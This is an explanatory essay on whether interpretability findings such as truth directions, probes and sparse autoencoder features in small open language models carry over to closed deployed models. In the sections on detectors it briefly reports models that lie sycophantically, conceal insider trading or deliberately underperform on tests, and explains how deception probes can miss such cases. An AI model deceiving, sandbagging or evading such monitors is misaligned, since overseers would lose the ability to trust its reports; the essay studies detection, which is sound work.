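# What Interpretability Findings in One Language Model Show About Another

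## The argument from a studied model to a deployed one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its output. Researchers who study language models this way mostly use small models, or models whose weights (the learned numbers that define a model) anyone can download. Other people then cite the findings in discussions of the large commercial models that the public uses. The *source model* is the one in which researchers made a finding, and the *target model* is the one that someone wants to draw a conclusion about. Whether the conclusion is sound depends on how much internal structure separately trained models share.

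### What researchers find inside a model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has its own list of numbers, the model's *activations* at that point. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer these lists form a *residual stream*. Attention modules, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately, read from the stream and add their results back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream at layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving aside a rescaling step:

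$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the token, and the other terms are what the attention modules and MLP blocks have added so far.

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents internally. Often it takes the form of a *direction*, a vector in the space of activations along which the property varies. A much-studied candidate is truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", some true and some false, to Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activations over the closing full stop. They then took the average activation for true statements, $\mu^+$, and the average for false ones, $\mu^-$, and subtracted:

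$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The vector $\theta$ is a candidate truth direction. For a new statement with activation $x$, the score $\theta^\top x$ is higher the more the activation resembles those of true statements. A simple classifier like this, built on activations, is called a *linear probe*. Researchers can also fit one in other ways, most commonly by logistic regression.

A probe can find a direction in a model's activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that direction. To test this, researchers change the activations and observe the output. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream, and *ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies along it. In the simplest version of the test in *From Directions to Cones* (2025), the model answers Yes or No to a factual statement. If the direction encodes truth, adding it while the model processes a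 false statement should change the answer from No to Yes, and ablating it on a true statement should change the answer from Yes to No.

The truth probe needs labelled statements, so it can only find a property that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a *latent*, and a latent that was active mostly on false statements would be a candidate truth feature. SAEs became popular because single neurons are a poor unit of analysis, since many respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

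A feature is something a model represents, and a *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the Paris example, the circuit would consist of the attention heads and MLP blocks that retrieve the country Paris is in, compare it with the country in the sentence, and write the result along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark traced part of this path. They ran the model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing the activations over the end of the sentence strongly affected whether the model output TRUE or FALSE. This result locates the information but doesn't explain how the model computed it.

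### Strong, weak and partial universality

The best-known statement of the idea that findings should carry over is in an essay about image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that features connect into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the third claim universality and supported it with a couple of low-level visual features. For example, they found units that detect curves in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, four image classifiers of different design. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that rigorous support would require finding the same features, and the same weights between them, over several layers of several models.

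Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up each new model in it. If universality was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models and study each one separately. Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer and others do not.

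Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, defined two forms of universality: in the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while in the weak form, models share common principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. They tested both on small networks whose task has a known mathematical structure. In the main experiment, the network received two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects, $a$ and $b$, and had to output the single reordering $c$ that has the same effect as both together. There are several ways to represent each reordering $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that combining reorderings corresponds to multiplying their matrices, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The networks had learned to convert the inputs to such matrices, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$,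 which is largest when $c$ is correct.

All the networks used this algorithm, but not all with the same matrices. The main network relied on two of the six available non-trivial families, while networks with other random seeds or settings learned other families, in a different number and order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong one. Under weak universality, someone who has understood one such network knows which mechanisms the next one may contain, but has to examine it to learn which of them it does contain. These were toy networks with a known mathematical answer, and the result does not establish how far this applies to language models.

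Researchers use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently, so "evidence for universality" can mean rather different things in two papers. For Barez and colleagues, the weak form says that models may converge on the same algorithms even where they encode them differently, and the strong form says that their internal representations converge on one canonical form. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) divides universality further into four kinds: the same input-output behaviour, the same algorithm, the same information in the representations, and the same specialised components.

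*Partial universality* is the view that some features and circuits recur across independently trained models and others do not. The weak form of universality instead concerns the level of description at which models agree. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, expected something like partial universality when they compared a transformer with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. They doubted both that all models are internally identical and that they implement wholly distinct algorithms. If partial universality holds, we cannot draw conclusions about a given feature from universality alone until someone has found out whether features like it recur.

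### Why anyone argues this way

Every technique described above requires access to the model's activations, and most require altering them. The companies that build most frontier models keep the weights closed and sell access to the outputs. An outside researcher can send such a model the sentence about Paris and read the reply, but cannot compute $\mu^+$ or $\mu^-$. As one would expect, three studies of truth directions all used models with open weights. Marks and Tegmark used LLaMA-2, and warned that some of their results might not apply to other model families. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used four Llama and Gemma models, the largest with nine billion parameters. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters.

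Secrecy is only part of the reason researchers begin with small models. Even for developers, who have full access to their own models, taking a circuit apart by hand is slow work, and Barez and colleagues count poor scaling to large models among the main limits of the field. Chughtai and colleagues describe a shift towards toy models for the same reason, and say this approach relies on universality. If universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the state-of-the-art models in actual use, but if it is false, they think the field should put its effort into automated methods that work directly on the models of interest.

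### The four premises

Suppose someone claims that a closed commercial assistant has a truth direction, and cites the work on Llama as evidence. This argument has four premises.

1. The finding holds in the source model.
2. Findings of its kind recur across independently trained models at some rate.
3. The target model belongs to the class of models for which researchers measured that rate.
4. What recurs is the property that the claim about the target needs.

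Therefore the finding probably holds in the target model.

The conclusion includes "probably" because the target may be one of the exceptions even if all four premises are true. Doubt about any premise should further lower confidence in the conclusion.

Premise 1 is often less safe than it looks, because "the model has a truth direction" leaves out the conditions under which the finding held. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements about cities. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards. From layer 4 onwards, the probe was nearly perfect on the kind of statement it was trained on. When the same statements had a "not" in them, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In those layers,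 the probe had picked up something nearer to sentence polarity than to truth, and one direction worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. For arithmetic statements, a usable direction appeared in much later layers, and an instruction to assess correctness also changed the geometry. The claim one can take from this model to another is therefore limited to certain layers, tasks and prompts.

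Premise 2 relies on a *recurrence rate*, the share of findings of a given kind in one model that have a match in another. Calculating this rate requires choosing which kind of finding to count and a *matching criterion*, the test for whether components of two models count as the same. Both choices greatly affect the result. Gurnee and colleagues counted only 1–5% of individual neurons as universal across GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialization, while Wang and colleagues found close matches for a far larger share of SAE latents. A truth direction is not a neuron and may not be an SAE latent, so anyone who cites a rate for it first needs to explain why that rate is relevant.

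The problem with premise 3 is that a deployed frontier model differs from the usual source models in size, in training data, often in architecture, and in the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The truth direction is sensitive to at least two of these differences, one of which is size. Marks and Tegmark plotted statements of the form "x is larger than y" together with statements of the form "x is smaller than y" in three models from one family. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the points clustered by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones in each set, but along opposite directions. A single direction worked for both sets only in the 70-billion model. A reader who had seen only the smallest model's results would have concluded that no common truth direction exists.

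Further training can also affect how well a probe works. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false claims and tested them on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own earlier answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 for the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59. We therefore can't assume that a result measured on a base model holds for an assistant built from it, let alone for one that another company built on a different base.

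Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. Two latents are usually matched by checking that they are active on the same inputs. If they are, both models have something that responds to the same property of the input, which is enough to claim that the feature is present in both. But this is not evidence about what happens when someone steers along the second latent. People who carry a finding from one model to another may have any of several properties in mind, and a rate measured for one property does not apply to the others.

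### Four claims about the target

"The target has a truth direction" can mean any of four things: that the feature exists, that it has a causal role, that a detector built on it works, or that the target has no other mechanism for the behaviour. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before it.

To show that a model has a direction for truth, a probe has to succeed on statements unlike those it was trained on, and rival explanations have to fail. Marks and Tegmark have good evidence on both points. Their probes, trained on comparisons of numbers, were more than 95% accurate on claims about the meaning of Spanish words in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. To rule out that the probes were tracking how plausible a text is, they also trained some on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings, and those did worse than chance on several of the true/false sets. Ying and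 colleagues also found a direction that separates true statements from false ones in every domain they tried.

A direction has a *causal role* only if changing it changes the output in the predicted way. Marks and Tegmark scored this on a scale where 0 means that steering had no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE with as much confidence as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction fitted by logistic regression on the city statements scored 0.13, while the difference-of-means direction from the same statements scored 0.77, although the two probes classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58 respectively, and logistic regression scored higher when the task was to turn true into false. Concluding from the smaller model that logistic regression finds directions with little causal effect would therefore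 have been wrong for the larger one.

The effect of an intervention can also be misleading. The difference-of-means direction from the likely and unlikely texts scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, despite being a bad truth classifier. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and likelihood were closely correlated in the test statements. A causal claim therefore needs a *specificity control*, a comparison intervention of equal size, for instance along a random direction, to show that the effect is specific to the direction being tested.

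Ying and colleagues found a general direction that tracks truth across domains but does not improve the model's answers when used for steering. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama along several truth directions and measured, over 1,024 factual questions, how much its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one changed. Directions specific to one domain increased that preference by an average of 0.05 on a log-probability scale, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. They suggest that the general probe may be adding together several specific directions that the model uses, even though the model does not use the sum itself. The effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, which may have put the general direction at a disadvantage because it also picks up variation related to sycophancy. Still, anyone planning to make a target model more honest by steering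 along a general truth direction should want evidence that this works on that model first.

A detector has to work on the cases it is meant to catch, and neither of the earlier claims provides evidence that it will. The direction it reads does not strictly need a causal role, since a direction that steers nothing may still be a usable signal. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes how earlier work typically trains deception probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and on role-play, then tests them on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a test. The gap between the training cases and the real ones can be wide. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes that Ying and colleagues trained on any one type of truth carried over well to the other types and to some of the realistic benchmarks,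 but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, barely better than guessing. Performance recovered when they added sycophantic lies and the other hard cases to the training set, so the activations did contain the information, but the original training data lacked the examples needed to detect it. An outside researcher cannot make the same fix on a closed target, because they have neither the activations to retrain on nor a list of the kinds of lie that matter.

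The last claim, that the model has no other way to represent a statement as false, is the most demanding, and people tend to make it without noticing. An auditor assumes it when they ablate the truth direction, or monitor it and see nothing, and conclude that the model is not representing its statements as false. The one model that has been searched thoroughly had many other ways. Ying and colleagues fitted a truth direction, removed it from the activations, fitted another on what was left, and repeated the procedure. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each classified truth well across domains, and further directions specific to single domains remained after those. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that being able to steer refusal (declining a harmful request) with one direction does not show that no other structure contributes to it.

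A high recurrence rate does not support this claim, because it measures only the share of components found in the source model that have a match in the target. A mechanism that only the target has is not counted. One can also measure how much of the target has a counterpart in the source, as Wang and colleagues did in a supplementary analysis. Both measurements require activations from both models.

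## What it means for two models to share a feature or circuit

When researchers report that a second model has "the same" feature or circuit, they may have compared when it is active, how the surrounding activations are arranged, how it affects the output, or how the model computes the result. They may also have tested whether a tool built on one model works on the other. Models can match in one of these respects and differ in another, so the kind of match researchers find has to support the claim they make.

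### Five senses of sameness

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each have only two numbers per token. Model A stores how true a statement is in the first number and how formal it is in the second. Model B stores the same two properties, but its activations are model A's rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise.

| Statement | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| True, neutral in style | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
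| Uncertain, formal | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| False, informal | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The truth direction is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. The three statements score 2, 0 and −2 along both, so the two directions have perfectly *correlated activation* on the same inputs. Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons for this kind of sameness. For each neuron in one GPT-2 model, they searched four other models for the neuron whose activation correlated with it most strongly. They then subtracted a baseline, the best correlation they could get after randomly rotating the other model's layer, to see whether individual neurons match any better than arbitrary directions do. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge has no principled basis, and 1–5% of neurons met it.

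The distances between the three statements are also identical in A and B, so the models have the same *overall geometry*. One way to measure this is to list each input's ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) used this measure and found that the overlap was typically higher for SAE latents than for the activations they came from. The score averages over many inputs and all properties at once, so one missing feature would barely change it. A high score therefore doesn't show that both models have a direction that carries truth, let alone identify that direction.

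Applying A's truth probe to B unchanged gives scores of 0, −1 and 1, and the false statement scores highest. Both models represent truth, but they don't share a *dictionary*, a set of directions that can be used to interpret the activations of both. An SAE trained on A would give wrong results on B for the same reason.

The table doesn't show whether either model uses the information about truth that it carries. To test for the same *causal role*, researchers have to intervene in both models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) treats this as a separate question from matching. It first matches neurons by correlation, then sets the outputs of matched and unmatched neurons to zero and compares the effects. The two questions can have different answers. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks for solving physics equations, not language models, SAEs trained on the same network from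 different random seeds found quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 after matching. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Yet the measured localisation of causal effects was stable across separately trained networks.

Finally, the models may use the same *algorithm* or different ones. Model A might classify the Paris sentence by retrieving the country Paris is in and comparing it with the country named, while model B might detect phrases that were common in its training data. They could give the same answers for all three statements in the table but different answers about an unfamiliar city. Wang and colleagues state the universality hypothesis at this level, as convergence on similar algorithms for similar tasks. But Chughtai and colleagues showed with toy networks that sharing an algorithm does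 not guarantee that any particular feature matches.

### Trott's five axes

These comparisons mostly concern features in finished models. For circuits, one can also ask where in the network they sit and when in training they appear. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, took inspiration from the ways neuroscientists classify cells and proposed five axes along which a finding might carry over:

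- Functional: components in both models meet the same definition of what they do, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they emerge at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact in the same way with other components, as an induction head does with the head that supplies its input.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

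Trott thinks functional agreement is probably the only axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other axes describe how far the similarity goes, and agreement on them can raise confidence that a match is real. They also make claims more precise. For example, a prediction that both models have a certain kind of head in layer 3 can fail even if both models have such a head.

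Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on a very simple component, the attention head that looks one token back. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ directs from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1. The models came from Pythia, a suite of open models that the research group EleutherAI released with snapshots from training. Trott used nine random seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and scored every head on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training.

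In all four sizes, heads of this kind emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or after about 2 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train each model. A single smooth curve based only on training step explained 95% of the variance in the highest head score across all models and steps ($R^2 = 0.95$). The remaining differences were partly systematic, since the score in larger models began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

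The heads' positions were much less consistent. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Positions varied even more across model sizes, although there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. A researcher who found such a head in one Pythia model could confidently predict that another would have one, but would have to search for it.

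The experiment was meant as an easy case, and it does not extend very far. All 36 models come from one suite and saw the same data, so some of the similarity in timing may come from their shared training recipe. The curve also uses whichever head scores highest at each step, so it shows when some such head appears, not how a single head develops. More importantly, Trott identified the heads by their attention pattern and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, which is the one axis Trott considers necessary. For a closed target model, outsiders also have no snapshots from training, so they could not check the timing even if a claim depended on it.

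### Aligning two activation spaces

The 90-degree turn in the example may look contrived, but transformers allow it. As *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains, the residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that no particular set of axes is built into it. Suppose we rotate every activation $h$ by a matrix $Q$, and compensate by replacing each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WQ^\top$. Then

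$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. If we also rotate everything that writes to the stream, the model computes exactly the same function with different internal numbers. Two training runs that start from different random weights therefore have little reason to end up in the same orientation, and comparing their raw coordinates can hide a real similarity.

The standard remedy is an *orthogonal Procrustes fit*. It takes the activations of both models on the same tokens, subtracts each model's average, and finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings one set as close as possible to the other:

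$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F$$

Each row of $A_0$ and $A_N$ is one token's activation in the respective model, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the two-dimensional example, the squared distances between the activations in A and B are 8, 2 and 10, or 20 in total. Turning B's activations clockwise by an angle $\varphi$ changes the total to $20(1-\sin\varphi)$, which is zero at 90 degrees. After this turn, the truth probe from A gives the correct scores of 2, 0 and −2 on B.

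A single angle can't describe a rotation in hundreds of dimensions, but the best fit still has a formula. If the singular value decomposition of $A_N^\top A_0$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, then the best fit is $R = UV^\top$. Unlike the ridge-regression maps that some researchers fit between models, $R$ cannot stretch or compress the space.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied this method to SAEs. An SAE has two halves. Its encoder reads an activation and decides how active each latent should be, and its decoder adds up the latents' directions, stored as the columns of a matrix, to rebuild the activation. The usual score for the result $\hat{x}$ is explained variance:

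$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$ scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

McCann trained separate SAEs on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has 512 numbers per token. The dictionaries looked almost identical by the usual criterion. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match in the other dictionary with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. (On a toy transformer that tracks nested brackets, the share was at least 98%.) But when McCann applied the SAE from one seed to the activations of another, the average explained variance was negative from the third layer onwards and as low as −2.11, which means the SAE reconstructed those activations worse than a constant guess would have.

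Fitting a single rotation for each pair of models at each layer raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix, which would leave everything in place, was 31.99, compared with about 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Their rotation angles also matched those of random rotations. McCann concludes that separately trained models of the same design have the same features up to a random rotation.

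### Problems with the rotation result

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* is a single-author preprint, and the largest language model it covers has about 70 million parameters. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim about random rotations in particular and notes that nobody has tested the account on models with ten billion parameters or more.

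The main results are hard to reconcile. If the features of one seed are those of another rotated by $R$, the decoder columns should be rotated too. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R$ divided by 512, which on McCann's figures is 0.0006. But McCann measured more than 0.9 without applying any rotation. Chance matches cannot explain the difference, because the best match for a random direction among a dictionary's 4,096 entries in 512 dimensions has a cosine of roughly 0.16.

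McCann's explanation, that the decoder columns line up while the encoder reads from a rotated space, doesn't resolve the problem, because the encoder and decoder work in the same space. The decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations, so if those are rotated, its columns must be too.

A more mundane explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random numbers. Researchers often fix the random seed in their code, and two SAEs that begin with identical decoder columns will look alike if training moves the columns only a little. McCann trained the SAEs on about 65,000 tokens (256 sequences of 256), while those in the main experiments of Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, were trained on 8 billion. Neither McCann's paper nor the post states how the SAEs were initialised, so this is only a suspicion, but it would be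 easy to test by retraining them with different seeds and counting the matches again.

Paulo and Belrose raised a similar worry about another group's report of close matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, had started from the same seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on this. When they trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data but different seeds, only 42% of latents matched. Their criterion was stricter, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder, and they used a type of SAE that varies more between seeds. Even so, it would be strange if dictionaries from different models agreed far better than two dictionaries from one model. The 98% figure should not count as evidence that the models share features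 until someone rules out a common starting point.

The recovery after rotation does not depend on how the SAEs were initialized, because that test uses one SAE and two sets of activations. The test's weakness is that an SAE can score highly on data that contains no features, as long as the data has the same mean and covariance as the real activations. When McCann gave the toy model's SAE random Gaussian noise of this kind, the explained variance was between 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for the sibling models' activations after the fitted rotation. A rotation that aligned the main axes of variation could therefore restore most of the score without aligning any features.

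The random appearance of the rotations is also unsurprising. A Procrustes fit between two unrelated clouds of Gaussian points would also give a random-looking rotation, so this result cannot distinguish models that share all their features from models that share none.

A better test is whether each latent is active on the same tokens in both models. This test still gives some evidence for shared features, but it is weaker. Rotation raised the average correlation between a latent's activity on one Pythia seed and on another from below 0.08 in every layer to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. The share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. McCann attributes most of the difference between the models to rotation. But even a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to less than a fifth of the variance in a latent's activity, so rotation leaves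 much unexplained.

The causal evidence is weaker still. In the toy model, McCann removed each of ten components in one network and used the effects to predict what removing the corresponding component would do in four others. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99 that McCann had set. Ten data points make each correlation imprecise, but the networks' outputs agreed within the preset tolerance for three of the four pairs, so networks with matching outputs did not necessarily have components with matching causal roles.

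McCann also took three steering vectors from one Pythia seed, including one for positive versus negative sentiment, and added them unchanged to the other seeds. The vectors changed the outputs of those models 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but measured it with KL divergence, which captures how much the output probabilities changed and not in which direction. The result shows that the vectors disturbed the other models, but a random vector of the same size might have done so too. McCann advises practitioners to rotate a steering vector before using it on another model, but reports no experiment with a rotated vector.

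McCann's proposed test for larger models will not settle these questions. According to the post, the account would be false if, for some pair of large models, reconstruction with a fitted rotation did no better than reconstruction without one. But where the unrotated score is below zero, almost any sensible fit will beat it. It would be far more informative to compare when latents are active and what happens when someone steers along them.

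Two conclusions remain. Two models need to be aligned before their directions are compared, as we would already expect from the symmetry of the residual stream. There is also some evidence that, once very small models are aligned, a fair number of their latents are active on similar inputs.

### Which sense each claim needs

Claiming that the target has a feature requires evidence that a direction in the target responds to the same property of the input as the direction in the source. Correlated activation is the right sense of sharing here. The claim does not depend on which way the direction points, so it can hold even if one model's directions are rotated relative to the other's. A match on overall geometry or a good reconstruction score is not enough. If the claim names a layer, it also requires positional agreement, which Trott's results give little reason to expect even between seeds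 of one small model.

Establishing a component's causal role in the target model requires intervening on that model. The size of the component's weights is not enough evidence. In McCann's toy model, two attention heads had weights about as large as those of heads in active use, but removing these two heads changed the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.0001.

For a detector, what counts as a shared feature depends on what the auditor carries over from the source model to the target. Applying the source's probe to the target requires a dictionary that works on both models, which in practice means fitting a map first. If the auditor can train a new probe on the target, the target's activations only need to contain the information. Correlations over ordinary text are weak evidence that a detector will transfer, because they mostly reflect common cases. Two latents could agree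 on almost all text and still differ on the few statements in which a model is lying.

None of the five senses of sharing implies that the target has no other mechanism for a behaviour. Even if the two models share an algorithm, the target may have a second one that the source lacks.

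## How often features recur across models

Most published recurrence rates count a feature as recurring when its activations correlate with those of a feature in another model. The rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, and much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and how strictly they defined a match.

### Neurons

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues counted 1–5% of neurons as universal across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They chose these models to get a rough upper bound for models that differ in more ways. Their rate is the best known and one of the oldest, from before SAEs had become the usual tool for comparing models.

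They ran 100 million tokens through each model and scored every neuron $i$ in the first model by its *excess correlation* over the rotated baseline described earlier:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar{\rho}^{\,m}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $\rho^{m}_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, one of the four other models, and $\bar{\rho}^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the same correlation after the rotation. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, against 0.2 after rotation, scores 0.6 and passes the threshold of 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether larger models have proportionally fewer universal neurons, and three models are too few to tell.

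The neurons that passed were mostly easy to interpret. The largest family is unigram neurons, which activate on one particular word or part of a word and are mainly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a single letter, and 18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron. Other neurons respond to the previous token (for example, whether it contained a comma), the position in the text, grammatical properties such as negation or plurals, or topics such as medicine or places in Japan.

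Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons make a set of related tokens more likely, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons make such a set less likely. Entropy neurons change how confident the model is but mostly preserve the ranking of its predictions. Another group can effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text.

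Many of the universal neurons looked like near duplicates. For instance, 105 of them responded to the marker at the start of a text. The share of neurons that are universal therefore does not measure the share of distinct features that recur.

In 2025, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* used 5 million tokens to follow five small GPT-2 models through training. At the 0.5 threshold, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% three quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

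The study also reports that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than doing the same to non-universal ones. This would mean that the few components models share are the ones that matter most, but the comparison is hard to interpret. The text describes the control as zeroing all non-universal neurons, about 95% of the neurons in the MLP blocks. That would probably wreck the model, yet the reported change is minimal. The control group may have been much smaller, but the paper does not give its size. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so removing them might have a large effect regardless of their universality. A fair test would compare them with the same number of non-universal neurons of similar weight.

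One advantage of counting neurons is that they are part of the model, so anyone who repeats the measurement will look at the same ones. This rules out an unstable method for finding them as the cause of the low rate of recurrence, but the rate could still be low because neurons are the wrong thing to count.

### SAE latents in different models

Wang and colleagues compared both units on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which differ in architecture but share a tokenizer and training data. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model, ran 1 million tokens through both models, and recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba.

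The average match between Pythia's latents and Mamba's was 0.68. More than 55% of the Pythia latents had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. If the Pythia latents were instead matched against a random SAE with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, the average would be below 0.196 in 99% of cases. Neurons matched much less closely than latents, with an average of 0.29 and fewer than 15% above 0.4. Matches also tended to sit at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 would typically have its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

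The latents with near-perfect matches were mostly very simple, such as ones active on a single token. Latents that GPT-4o rated as more complex had lower correlations. But a low correlation does not mean that the feature is missing from the other model. One Pythia latent was active on names for written works, such as treatises and biographies. Its best match in Mamba also responded to books and similar works, but the correlation was only 0.355. Two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. A rate based on correlation therefore tends to understate how often abstract features recur, and these are usually the features an auditor cares about.

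Matches between individual latents don't show whether the latents are arranged similarly relative to one another in different models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired each latent in one model with the most correlated latent in the other. They then removed latents that were active mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

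They compared the directions of the remaining latents with two measures. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main axes and calculates how well combinations of axes in one model correlate with combinations in the other. RSA tests whether latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Their baseline was the same latents paired at random. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, but still far above its baseline of 0.0004.

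Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for particular concepts between models. Latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA between two Pythia models, against 0.15 for random pairs. Latents for countries scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but 0.39 between two Gemma models, and the Gemma score was not significantly better than chance. These scores are rough because the emotion and country groups contained only 21 to 35 latents each.

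These results are good evidence that the latents that passed the filters are arranged similarly in both models. Neither the 20% nor the 0.70 measures how often latents recur, because the filters kept only pairs that already shared a keyword, and a discarded latent may have a counterpart that the pairing missed.

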